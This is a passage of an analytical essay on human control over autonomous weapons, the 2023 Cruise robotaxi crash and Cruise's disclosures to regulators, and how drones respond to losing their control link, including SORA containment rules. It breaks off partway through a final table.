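The Israeli Harpy has no video feed. It flies to an area, detects radar transmissions and dives at a transmitter that matches its target criteria. Just Security dates this ability to the early 1990s and describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The operator chooses the area and the type of target but does not confirm the individual radar on a screen. The same manufacturer's later Harop carries a camera and lets the operator approve or abort the attack.

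A radar signal is fairly good evidence that a radar is present, but it contains no information about the people nearby, so the user has to judge the consequences before launch. That judgment can go badly out of date during a long flight. According to an article quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020), the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. The article suggests that fixed limits on range could provide some control without human monitoring.

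*Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, offers a way to test that suggestion. It describes older defensive weapons that shoot at incoming projectiles. Their users know roughly where the weapon will apply force, stand close enough to notice changes and switch it off, and can predict what will trigger it because the target profile is simple. The Harpy also has a simple target profile, but its user may be far away and knows only the general area of the strike. A range limit makes that area smaller, but the user still doesn't know what has moved into it. The Patriot nearly met all three conditions and still shot down friendly aircraft, so meeting them makes control easier but doesn't guarantee it.

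Work describes a similar weapon that the US military developed, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). It could fly as far as 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers matching its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially over larger areas or longer missions, and never fielded it. A data link would have allowed input from an operator, but it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack.

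By contrast, the US used the CBU-105 bomb in Iraq in 2003, although its 40 small warheads also pick out armoured vehicles by themselves. A person first selects the group of vehicles, and the warheads cover at best an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. LOCAAS could search an area more than 2,000 times as large.

Lawyers disagree about whether a person must watch the target. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Without video, a change at the target is unlikely to become apparent to anyone. Jensen argues that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but does not specify that a human must perform it, so future machines might do it as well as people or better. That reading is defensible, but a weapon that senses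 only radar signals cannot perform the analysis.

### Bode and Watts's survey

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) used public information to catalogue 24 loitering munitions and their automated and autonomous functions. They also examined how armed forces had used such weapons in recent wars. According to the University of Southern Denmark, which published the report, they investigated whether developing, testing and fielding these weapons since the 1980s has affected practices and norms of human control over force.

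Bode and Watts found that a person still authorises the strikes of most existing loitering munitions, but they argue that the weapons have set worrying precedents. It has become less certain how much control operators have over particular targeting decisions, and armed forces have used the munitions against people and in populated areas, with potentially indiscriminate effects. Bode and Watts want states to keep direct, real-time human assessment of each target and to agree on binding rules.

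The distinction between authorising a strike and controlling it is useful. If software proposes the target and the operator has ten seconds to check it on a blurred video feed, the operator may authorise the strike while exercising little judgment.

The method relies on public information, a weakness that is hard to avoid with this subject. That information is largely what manufacturers advertise, and companies have reasons to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down to critics. Such material is a better guide to what a weapon might do than to what its operators let it do.

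Just Security recounts a 2021 UN report that described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya, against retreating forces and without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator performs the weapon's precision strikes. The lack of a data connection alone doesn't prove full autonomy, because an operator could have chosen the target before the connection ended.

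### Why jamming led to guidance without a link

The operator receives video from the munition and sends commands back to it. A jammer drowns out either signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if a munition is 10 kilometres from its operator and 200 metres from a jammer of equal power, the noise reaches it about 2,500 times as strongly as the commands (ignoring antennas and terrain). Jamming disrupts the video at the operator's receiver. An operator who loses only the command link may see an attack but be unable to stop it. Hills and buildings can also block the video as the munition descends, so the link is liable to fail during the final dive, when the picture would be clearest.

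Makers responded to jamming by letting the munition finish the attack by itself. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the link, as Just Security notes, although operators mostly flew them until the final dive. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russia and Ukraine now routinely use drones for which an operator finds and marks a target, and software stays locked on to it for the final seconds even if jamming cuts the radio. Soldiers call this "last-mile autonomy". Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which preserves the video and the controls under jamming but can snag or break.

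This kind of guidance carries out the operator's choice but removes the chance to revise it. In Ukrainian tests in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and then hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 500 metres in 12.5 seconds. In that time, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 125 metres and could pull up beside a queue of civilians. If the link still worked, the operator could call off the attack for most of that time; otherwise, the drone would need software that recognised the civilians and broke off the attack by itself.

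The public evidence on these weapons varies in quality. Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold during 2026 and that a human decides when to use the technology. The ministry is an interested party, and without the number of attempts, the tenfold figure doesn't measure reliability or mistaken targets. Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still chose the final targets on their screens, though the drones could continue after losing the signal. Ukrainian intelligence claims that the V2U, a Russian munition deployed in February 2025, can select targets by itself.

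### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target occurred on 6 July 2026, when about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three. Hindustan Times summarises an investigation by the New York Times, which spoke to Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and the forensic investigators who examined the wreckage.

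The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Two contained small commercial computers whose unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code specifying what the drones had been trained to attack. Operators chose the petrol station, and the software then chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

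Not everyone accepts that such weapons are in use. A November 2026 report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *Гутериш настоя за ограничения върху оръжията, способни да убиват без човешка намеса*, cited the news agency DPA as writing that experts had so far seen no evidence of fully autonomous weapons in armed conflict. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since people had chosen the petrol station. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* is also more cautious about the software, writing that it "appeared to use visual recognition". The missing antennas and recovered code are more specific evidence than DPA's general statement, though they come from one side in the war. They make it very likely that nobody could have called off the attack, but it is less certain which object the software had selected.

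A video link might not have saved the three people, because the operator would have had to notice the error in time and be willing to abort. The people who launched the drones had already accepted an attack on a petrol station in a city. The drone's software also didn't stop the attack when it went off course. Either it didn't detect the miss or it wasn't programmed to respond.

### US Directive 3000.09

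The Pentagon classifies such weapons mainly by who selects the target. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. A munition that finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator marked is therefore semi-autonomous, even if its link to the operator is cut, while a weapon sent to find any radar or propane tank is autonomous.

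The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, even if they also have a semi-autonomous mode. The exceptions are mainly for human-supervised weapons that defend against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

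The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that, if communications failed or deteriorated, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be unable to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A weapon could still guide itself to its selected target on the final approach, but it could not search for a replacement.

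The 2023 version has no such rule. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of a "failure", and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Much of the old protection survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because a weapon that chose new targets after losing its link would no longer meet that definition. But the new wording leaves more to judgment than the old rule, which stated explicitly what the weapon must not do if the link was lost.

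US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from its operator if it can't stay within set limits. The 2012 version limited only the time, and the 2023 version added a geographic area and other relevant constraints. A jammed munition can't reach its operator, so it must end the engagement. The directive doesn't specify whether the munition should then self-destruct, crash somewhere empty or return. The same question arises when an unarmed drone loses its control link.

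These limits work only if someone sets them sensibly. A scenario in Just Security involves a swarm sent after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the directive does not make clear whether the weapons may search for them individually. At 30 km/h a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so an area large enough to contain them all could include several villages.

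### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A munition without a link does not meet that definition in flight. No update appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest available.

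Other Pentagon guidance has changed in the meantime. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers a targeting doctrine approved in April. The doctrine describes a possible future shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them under human monitoring. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That response concerns present practice, so it doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine.

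It is also unclear how closely projects follow existing guidance on monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

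In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would go further than the directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the law would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, adequate monitoring data and fail-safes that enable manual control. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply the figures that manufacturers and ministries leave out. An operator can't take manual control of a munition whose link is jammed, so it would need an automatic fail-safe, such as software that breaks off the dive if the marked vehicle leaves a preset area.

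## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

An automatic fail-safe can injure someone if it responds to the wrong problem. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then automatically began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

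Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities commission. Stanford CIS criticises the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the two reports into one timeline and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

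### Seventeen seconds

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside the Nissan. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times in the table are measured from when the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She steps into the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
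| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 s | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 s | It starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
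| +5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop | slowing |
| +8.8 s | It comes to rest | 0 |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear by the time the car arrived. That prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that the car may have broken a California rule on approaching people in crossings, and its speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide or that a collision could throw her into the robotaxi's lane.

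Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have narrowly avoided the pedestrian if its software had commanded braking when she landed in its lane, about half a second earlier than it did. Exponent also writes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision.

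A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent allows drivers 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, and she was in the lane for less than 0.8 seconds. But Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software kept the car where it was in some cases and pulled it out of traffic in many others. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

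The robotaxi detected the impact but recorded it as a side collision. The software worked out where the car had been hit from the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand, and it had tracked the woman only intermittently since the Nissan struck her. She was lying so close to the front of the robotaxi that its laser scanners could detect little more than a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

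The software mistook the impact for a side collision, which it rated as less severe than a frontal one. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software ordered a stop in the outermost lane, a manoeuvre meant to reach a minimal risk condition. The car was already in that lane, but its digital map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not accept its position as a suitable stopping place. Exponent calls the mistaken side collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If either the collision type or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

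After a collision, the software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, including objects it couldn't identify. It still moved the car because it had misjudged the pedestrian's position, so recognising her as a person would not have been enough to prevent this.

A camera on the left side provided further evidence of her position, showing her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Koopman also criticises the software for not accounting for a pedestrian it had lost track of a few feet away. If it had recorded her as missing, it could have kept the car stationary until someone located her.

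The car stopped because her body was resisting its motion and made a wheel spin. Luu, in detailed notes on the law firm's report, records that the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor and brought the car to a halt. Without that response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The dragging had also started because of a wrong diagnosis.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a safeguard that responds only to broken components would not have kept the car still after its first stop. The pull-over also worked as designed. It would have been reasonable after a scrape along the door, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. The safety of a programmed response depends on whether the software has diagnosed the situation correctly, so the software should not move a car after a collision without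 good evidence of where everyone is.

### What the remote staff could have done

Contractors at an assistance centre in Arizona monitored the cars remotely. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, explains that they intervened only when a car requested help and did not drive the cars or watch their driving continuously. The robotaxi requested help after the collision but started to pull over without waiting for an answer.

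Within seconds, the car also sent the centre a three-second video, with sound, of the collision. A Cruise employee later interviewed the remote staff. According to the notes, one of them said, "You could see and hear the bumps," and another reported that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them.

Accounts differ on when remote assistance staff connected to the car. Koopman writes that they connected within five seconds of the impact, during the pull-over, with slightly delayed video. According to an internal message that Luu transcribes, Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved one or two lengths before remote assistance connected. Cruise later told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that staff had been connected when the car moved. These accounts could all be roughly right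 if the connection opened partway through the manoeuvre.

Whichever is right, nobody in Arizona could have prevented the car from moving off. They would have had to intervene within 1.83 seconds of the impact, or 0.05 seconds of the car's first stop. Even a person already watching would have needed about 3 seconds, with a link delay of 0.3 seconds and the average emergency takeover time of 2.7 seconds.

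They could hardly have shortened the dragging either. An operator who connected at 5 seconds and reacted in 2.7 would have sent a stop command at 7.7 seconds, when the car was already slowing and about a second from stopping. If understanding the scene took 7 seconds, the command would have come at 12 seconds, more than 3 seconds after the car stopped. That would probably have been too late even if the car had gone the full 100 feet, which takes about 9 seconds at 7.7 mph.

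It is also unclear whether the staff had a command to stop a moving car. They could apparently immobilise a stationary one, because rescuers asked them to do so through the car's voice link.

The remote staff could have helped more after the car stopped. They knew the car had hit a person, but Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called about two minutes after the crash. Cruise's incident team initially rated the crash as minor and took about two hours to raise the rating. At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, an engineer who had looked at the remote centre's data sent the first company-wide message about the car's second movement.

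### Staying put or waiting for a person

Cruise could have programmed its cars to stop and stay in place after any collision that might have involved a person. Koopman suggests that the company may have favoured pulling over because it had been publicly criticised for blocking roads, though the published investigation does not confirm this. Cruise robotaxis had clogged North Beach in August 2023, and city emergency crews had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads or disrupting their work. Smart Cities Dive reports that complaints about Cruise's cars, including stranded ones, began almost as soon as the service started in 2022.

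A rule that a car must stay where it stopped after hitting a pedestrian can delay an ambulance or cause another crash, but the total harm depends on how often the rule applies. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which summarises the regulator's investigation, reports five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, so the rule would have blocked a lane only a few times, or somewhat more often if it also covered collisions with unidentified objects. Cruise could still have let its cars pull over after breakdowns and minor scrapes. On 2 October, pulling over had almost no benefit because the car was already in the outermost lane.

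Waiting for a person to check would allow the car to clear the road sooner. If a remote operator connects within 5 seconds and needs 7 to 20 seconds to understand the scene, the car blocks the lane for 12 to 25 seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that one such collision in 100 leaves someone under the car. Waiting 25 seconds every time would block traffic for about 42 minutes over the 100 collisions and could spare one person from injuries like these. That seems well worth the delay, even if the real proportion is much smaller.

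The check could still fail if the operator gave a wrong answer, as happened with one of Waymo's help requests in Austin, or was busy with other cars. The car would therefore have to stay stopped until it received a clear answer, which could take many minutes during a citywide emergency. The operator would also need to see the area around the wheels, though on 2 October the short video of the collision should have been reason enough to keep the car still.

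Koopman would also have kept a safety driver in the car while the technology was immature. The driver could have felt the impact, shut off the automation and called an ambulance. This is probably the most reliable of the alternatives, but it gives up the main saving of a driverless taxi.

### The recall

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The driverless cars kept running in California until the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later.

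In November Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. The company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. In its recall filing, Cruise identified the danger as a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. The filing does not explain whether cars would wait for a human check when the software got the position wrong in some other way.

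Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash, too few to show reliably how rare such collisions were. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

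### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff giving the briefings planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. Internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. At a later meeting where the video played properly, city officials noticed the dragging and asked about it.

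Cruise showed journalists a shorter video that left out the dragging. Its press staff also told them the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and kept saying so after senior members of the communications team knew this was wrong. The company's first two written crash reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

The DMV said it imposed the suspension because the cars' behaviour was a danger to the public and because Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over. The department said this omission had made it harder to assess the cars' safety.

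Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. The firm had not interviewed any regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That admission is stronger evidence about intent than the law firm's finding, at least for the written report. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million over its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The injured woman reportedly received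 a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

Vogt resigned after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased business operations, and none of its automated driving software was in use on public roads.

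## Drones that lose their control link

A drone that loses its radio link can't wait indefinitely the way a stopped robotaxi can, and its pilot can't give it new instructions. So the designers and crew have to choose its response before take-off. An unarmed drone has to come down somewhere harmless, unlike a jammed munition that carries on to its target.

Losing the control link is routine and seldom serious, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The aircraft normally circles in place, and the crew almost always regains control soon.

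### What the aircraft does by itself

When a drone loses its control signal, its software typically starts a timer, so a dropout of a second or two does not trigger a response. If the timer runs out before the signal returns, the drone carries out one or more stored actions. For example, it might hover for 30 seconds, climb, fly home and land.

| Response | Purpose | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
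| Wait (circle or hover) | Gives the link time to return | Uses up fuel or battery |
| Climb | Clears hills or buildings that block the signal | May bring it closer to other aircraft |
| Follow a stored route | Keeps to a path that others can predict | The plan may be out of date |
| Return | Brings it back into radio range | The stored home position may be wrong |
| Land | Ends the flight under control | There may be people or water below |
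| End the flight | Stops it from escaping | It falls on whatever is below |

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes a small inspection drone that took off from a ship in the North Sea in April 2017. About 30 metres from the ship, it appeared to enter an emergency mode called "Come Home High", which indicated that it had lost its control link. Returning home can be difficult for a drone launched from a ship, because the ship may have moved since takeoff.

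The operator needs to know how the aircraft will respond when it loses its link. A NASA human-factors paper by Fern and colleagues found that lost-link procedures varied substantially between aircraft and missions. American civil airspace had no standard procedure, so operators agreed on one with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each aircraft and mission. A pilot who changed aircraft could therefore be wrong about what the new one would do after losing its link, when the pilot could no longer correct it. According to the paper, aircraft also do not always follow their stored procedures as the crew expects.

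### Geofences and flight termination

A geofence is a boundary stored in software. The aircraft repeatedly compares its position with the boundary and stops, turns back or lands if it reaches the edge. A geofence works without a radio link to the pilot, but it needs an accurate position. If the satellite position is wrong by 500 metres, the aircraft can fly 500 metres past the fence before the software reacts. A geofence that runs on the autopilot's computer also stops working if that computer crashes.

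An independent flight-termination system is separate equipment that does not rely on the shared computer. It ends the flight by cutting the motors, locking the control surfaces or opening a parachute. To work after the control link is lost, it needs its own trigger or radio receiver, because a command sent over the failed link won't arrive. Like the self-destruct mechanism in a mine, it stays idle until it is needed.

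A fixed-wing drone may glide a long way after its power is cut. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency, gives the example of one flying about 150 metres up that glides 20 metres for every metre it descends. With the motor off, it can travel another 2,990 metres. If the system also sets the control surfaces so that the drone can't glide, the guidance allows a buffer of only 151 metres.

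### The Fire Scout near Washington

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter with a maximum weight of 3,150 pounds, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that on 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing one at Patuxent River, Maryland, on a stored route over nearby Webster Field. FlightGlobal reported that the ground crew lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter should then have returned to base, but it flew 23 miles roughly north-north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, about 40 miles from the city.

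The crew knew the link had failed and kept the FAA informed. The helicopter's transponder was also sending the code for lost communications, which alerted air traffic controllers. The crew switched to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at Webster Field. They took about 30 minutes to regain control, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course*.

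A Navy admiral blamed a "software logic flaw". According to The Register, an operator's command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and the software abandoned the routine. Perhaps the software registered the link as restored when the command arrived and didn't check again. A test that cuts the link all at once might never reveal such a fault, because real links can drop in and out before they fail.

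The Register mentions no geofence or independent termination system. If the helicopter had neither, the return routine was the only automatic safeguard keeping it away from Washington after it lost its link. The remaining safeguards depended on people, who had time to act. If the helicopter covered the 23 miles in those 30 minutes, it averaged 46 mph and would have needed almost another hour to reach the city. Operators who knew the return routine well would still have expected it to work, so a spare ground station was more useful here than a better understanding of the system.

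US forces lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan after it failed to follow its safety procedures. As a last safeguard, a crewed fighter shot the drone down before it could cross the border.

### The Shadow's flight to Colorado

The RQ-7Bv2 Shadow is a 450-pound surveillance aircraft that soldiers launch from a catapult. On 31 January 2017, soldiers training at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, lost the link to one soon after launch. Nine days later a hiker found it, missing a wing, in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*.

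The soldiers knew the link had failed but apparently did not know the aircraft was still flying. They searched the local area and found nothing. Three days after the launch, the Army said the Shadow was "thought to have disintegrated upon impact" nearby, according to Army Times' *Army drone goes missing in Arizona*.

Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* gives the fullest account of the flight and describes radar data from the Civil Air Patrol. The Shadow flew east, then made a sharp 90-degree turn north after crossing into New Mexico. Radar lost it near the Colorado border after about 400 miles and 5 hours 10 minutes, an average of 77 mph. At that speed, the remaining 232 miles would have taken another three hours, for a total of a little over eight. The Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours, so it may well have flown until it ran out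 of fuel.

The Shadow's software can return it to the launch point if the link is lost. FLYING's *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* states that this routine did not run. Scharre told Stars and Stripes only that it may have failed, and he thought the aircraft had probably kept flying in whatever direction it last pointed. The sharp turn in New Mexico is hard to reconcile with a constant heading. The Army was still investigating at the time, and no finding seems to have become public since, so the cause remains unknown.

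A second ground station would have been useful only briefly, because the link reaches about 77 miles and the Shadow could cover that distance in an hour. Textron, the manufacturer, declined to discuss the aircraft's capabilities, so it is unclear whether this one had a geofence or could end its own flight. US Air Force procedures for the Shadow refer to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", which helps only if the aircraft flies to it.

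Radar was the only remaining source of information. If someone had recognised the Shadow's track that evening, they could have warned other aircraft and saved the Army from searching in the wrong state. The Fire Scout's crew made up for a failed automatic response because they knew their aircraft was still flying and could reach it by radio, while the Shadow's crew had neither advantage.

Investigators sometimes have to work without the wreckage. US Air Force investigators concluded that a Predator lost on 4 September 2017 had suffered a link failure and that, for unknown reasons, the crew could not re-establish the link. Nobody had found the aircraft by the end of the inquiry.

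### Containment under SORA

Europe's civil drone rules offer a standard for judging military flights like these, although they don't cover them. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for deciding how much safety evidence a drone operator must produce. EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025, and Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules for unmanned aircraft* (2026) reports that the agency's June 2026 rulebook incorporates it. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), made this version compulsory for new applications from 31 March 2026.

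SORA divides the space around a flight into zones. The widths below come from EASA's example of a 1.5-metre multirotor that flies at 10 metres per second and up to 100 metres high.

| Zone | What it is for | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Normal flight | The operator decides |
| Contingency volume | Stopping or turning back after straying | 22 m |
| Ground risk buffer | Coming down after leaving the contingency volume | 114 m, or 49 m if the operator calculates the fall |
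| Adjacent ground area | Where an escaped drone might crash | To 5 km from the contingency volume |

The first two zones together form the operational volume. The 22 metres consist of 7 for errors in position and mapping, 10 that the drone covers while the pilot takes one second to react, and 5 for stopping. One second is much shorter than the reaction times in the driving experiments, and it assumes a pilot who is already watching. If the drone leaves the operational volume, the crew or the equipment must immediately begin ending the flight.

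EASA sets three levels of containment, which depend on the aircraft's size, the number of people nearby and how much assurance the rest of the operation requires. At the low and medium levels, either no "probable" single failure may take the drone out of the operational volume, or the operator must show that the probability of leaving it is below one in 1,000 per flight hour. A probable failure is one that engineers expect at least once in the aircraft's lifetime. The high level extends the first option to "remote" failures, which are unlikely in any one aircraft but will probably occur several times across all aircraft of that type, and lowers the limit in the second option to one in 10,000 per flight hour.

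The medium and high levels add a stricter rule that no single failure, however unlikely, may take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. An operator can meet this with an independent termination system, a second emergency control system or a tether. The UK CAA's *COR*, the British version of these requirements, also accepts a fail-safe monitor that responds when something critical, such as navigation, fails. The CAA assesses evidence at every level, whereas EASA accepts a declaration at the low level.

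The single-failure rule matters because the probabilities multiply only if the failures are independent. ARPAS-UK's *Probability of a UAS flyaway* (2025) explains that a fly-away requires two things to happen, so:

chance of a fly-away = chance of leaving the volume × chance that termination fails

For low containment, SORA assumes one in 1,000 for the first and one in ten for the second, which gives one fly-away in 10,000 flight hours. In its replies to comments on a related standard, EASA assigns a termination system a failure probability of one in 100 per flight hour. If the system is also that likely to fail when needed, the rate drops to one fly-away in 100,000 flight hours.

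But suppose a false satellite position causes one departure in ten and also keeps the termination system from triggering. The chance of a fly-away is then 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about one in 9,000 hours. The shared fault cancels almost all the benefit of the better equipment. The Fire Scout had a similar weakness, because a single software flaw disabled its response to a lost link, an event every crew should expect.

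SORA also has gaps. In one of EASA's examples, a 2.5-metre drone flies at up to 30 metres per second near areas with 1,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometre. The operation needs only low containment, so the single-failure rule for the buffer doesn't apply. The adjacent area extends only as far as the drone can fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. At its average speed, the Shadow would cover about 6 kilometres in three minutes, but it travelled roughly 1,000. That limit seems too short for an aircraft that can stay up all day.

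### When to end the flight

A termination system lets the aircraft escape if it acts too late and causes unnecessary crashes if it acts too readily. ARPAS-UK points out that termination without a parachute means a direct crash, while a malfunction in a system with a parachute can leave the drone on a road. Wind also carries a drone under a parachute further. By EASA's formula, one that descends from 113 metres at 5 metres per second in a 10-metre-per-second wind drifts 226 metres, far beyond the 49-metre buffer for a fall without a parachute.

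The choice of trigger makes a large difference to the expected harm. In this example, a drone flies over farmland near a town, and all the figures are assumptions:

- The link fails once in 100 flight hours, and in 95 per cent of cases it returns within 30 seconds.
- If it doesn't return, the drone flies home, but this routine fails once in 100 attempts.
- Termination also fails once in 100 attempts, and every drone that escapes crashes in the town.
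- Each crash endangers 20 square metres. With 50 people per square kilometre on the farmland and 5,000 in the town, all outdoors, a crash kills 0.001 people on average on the farmland and 0.1 in the town.

Over 100,000 flight hours, the link fails 1,000 times.

| Policy | Crashes on farmland | Escapes into the town | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
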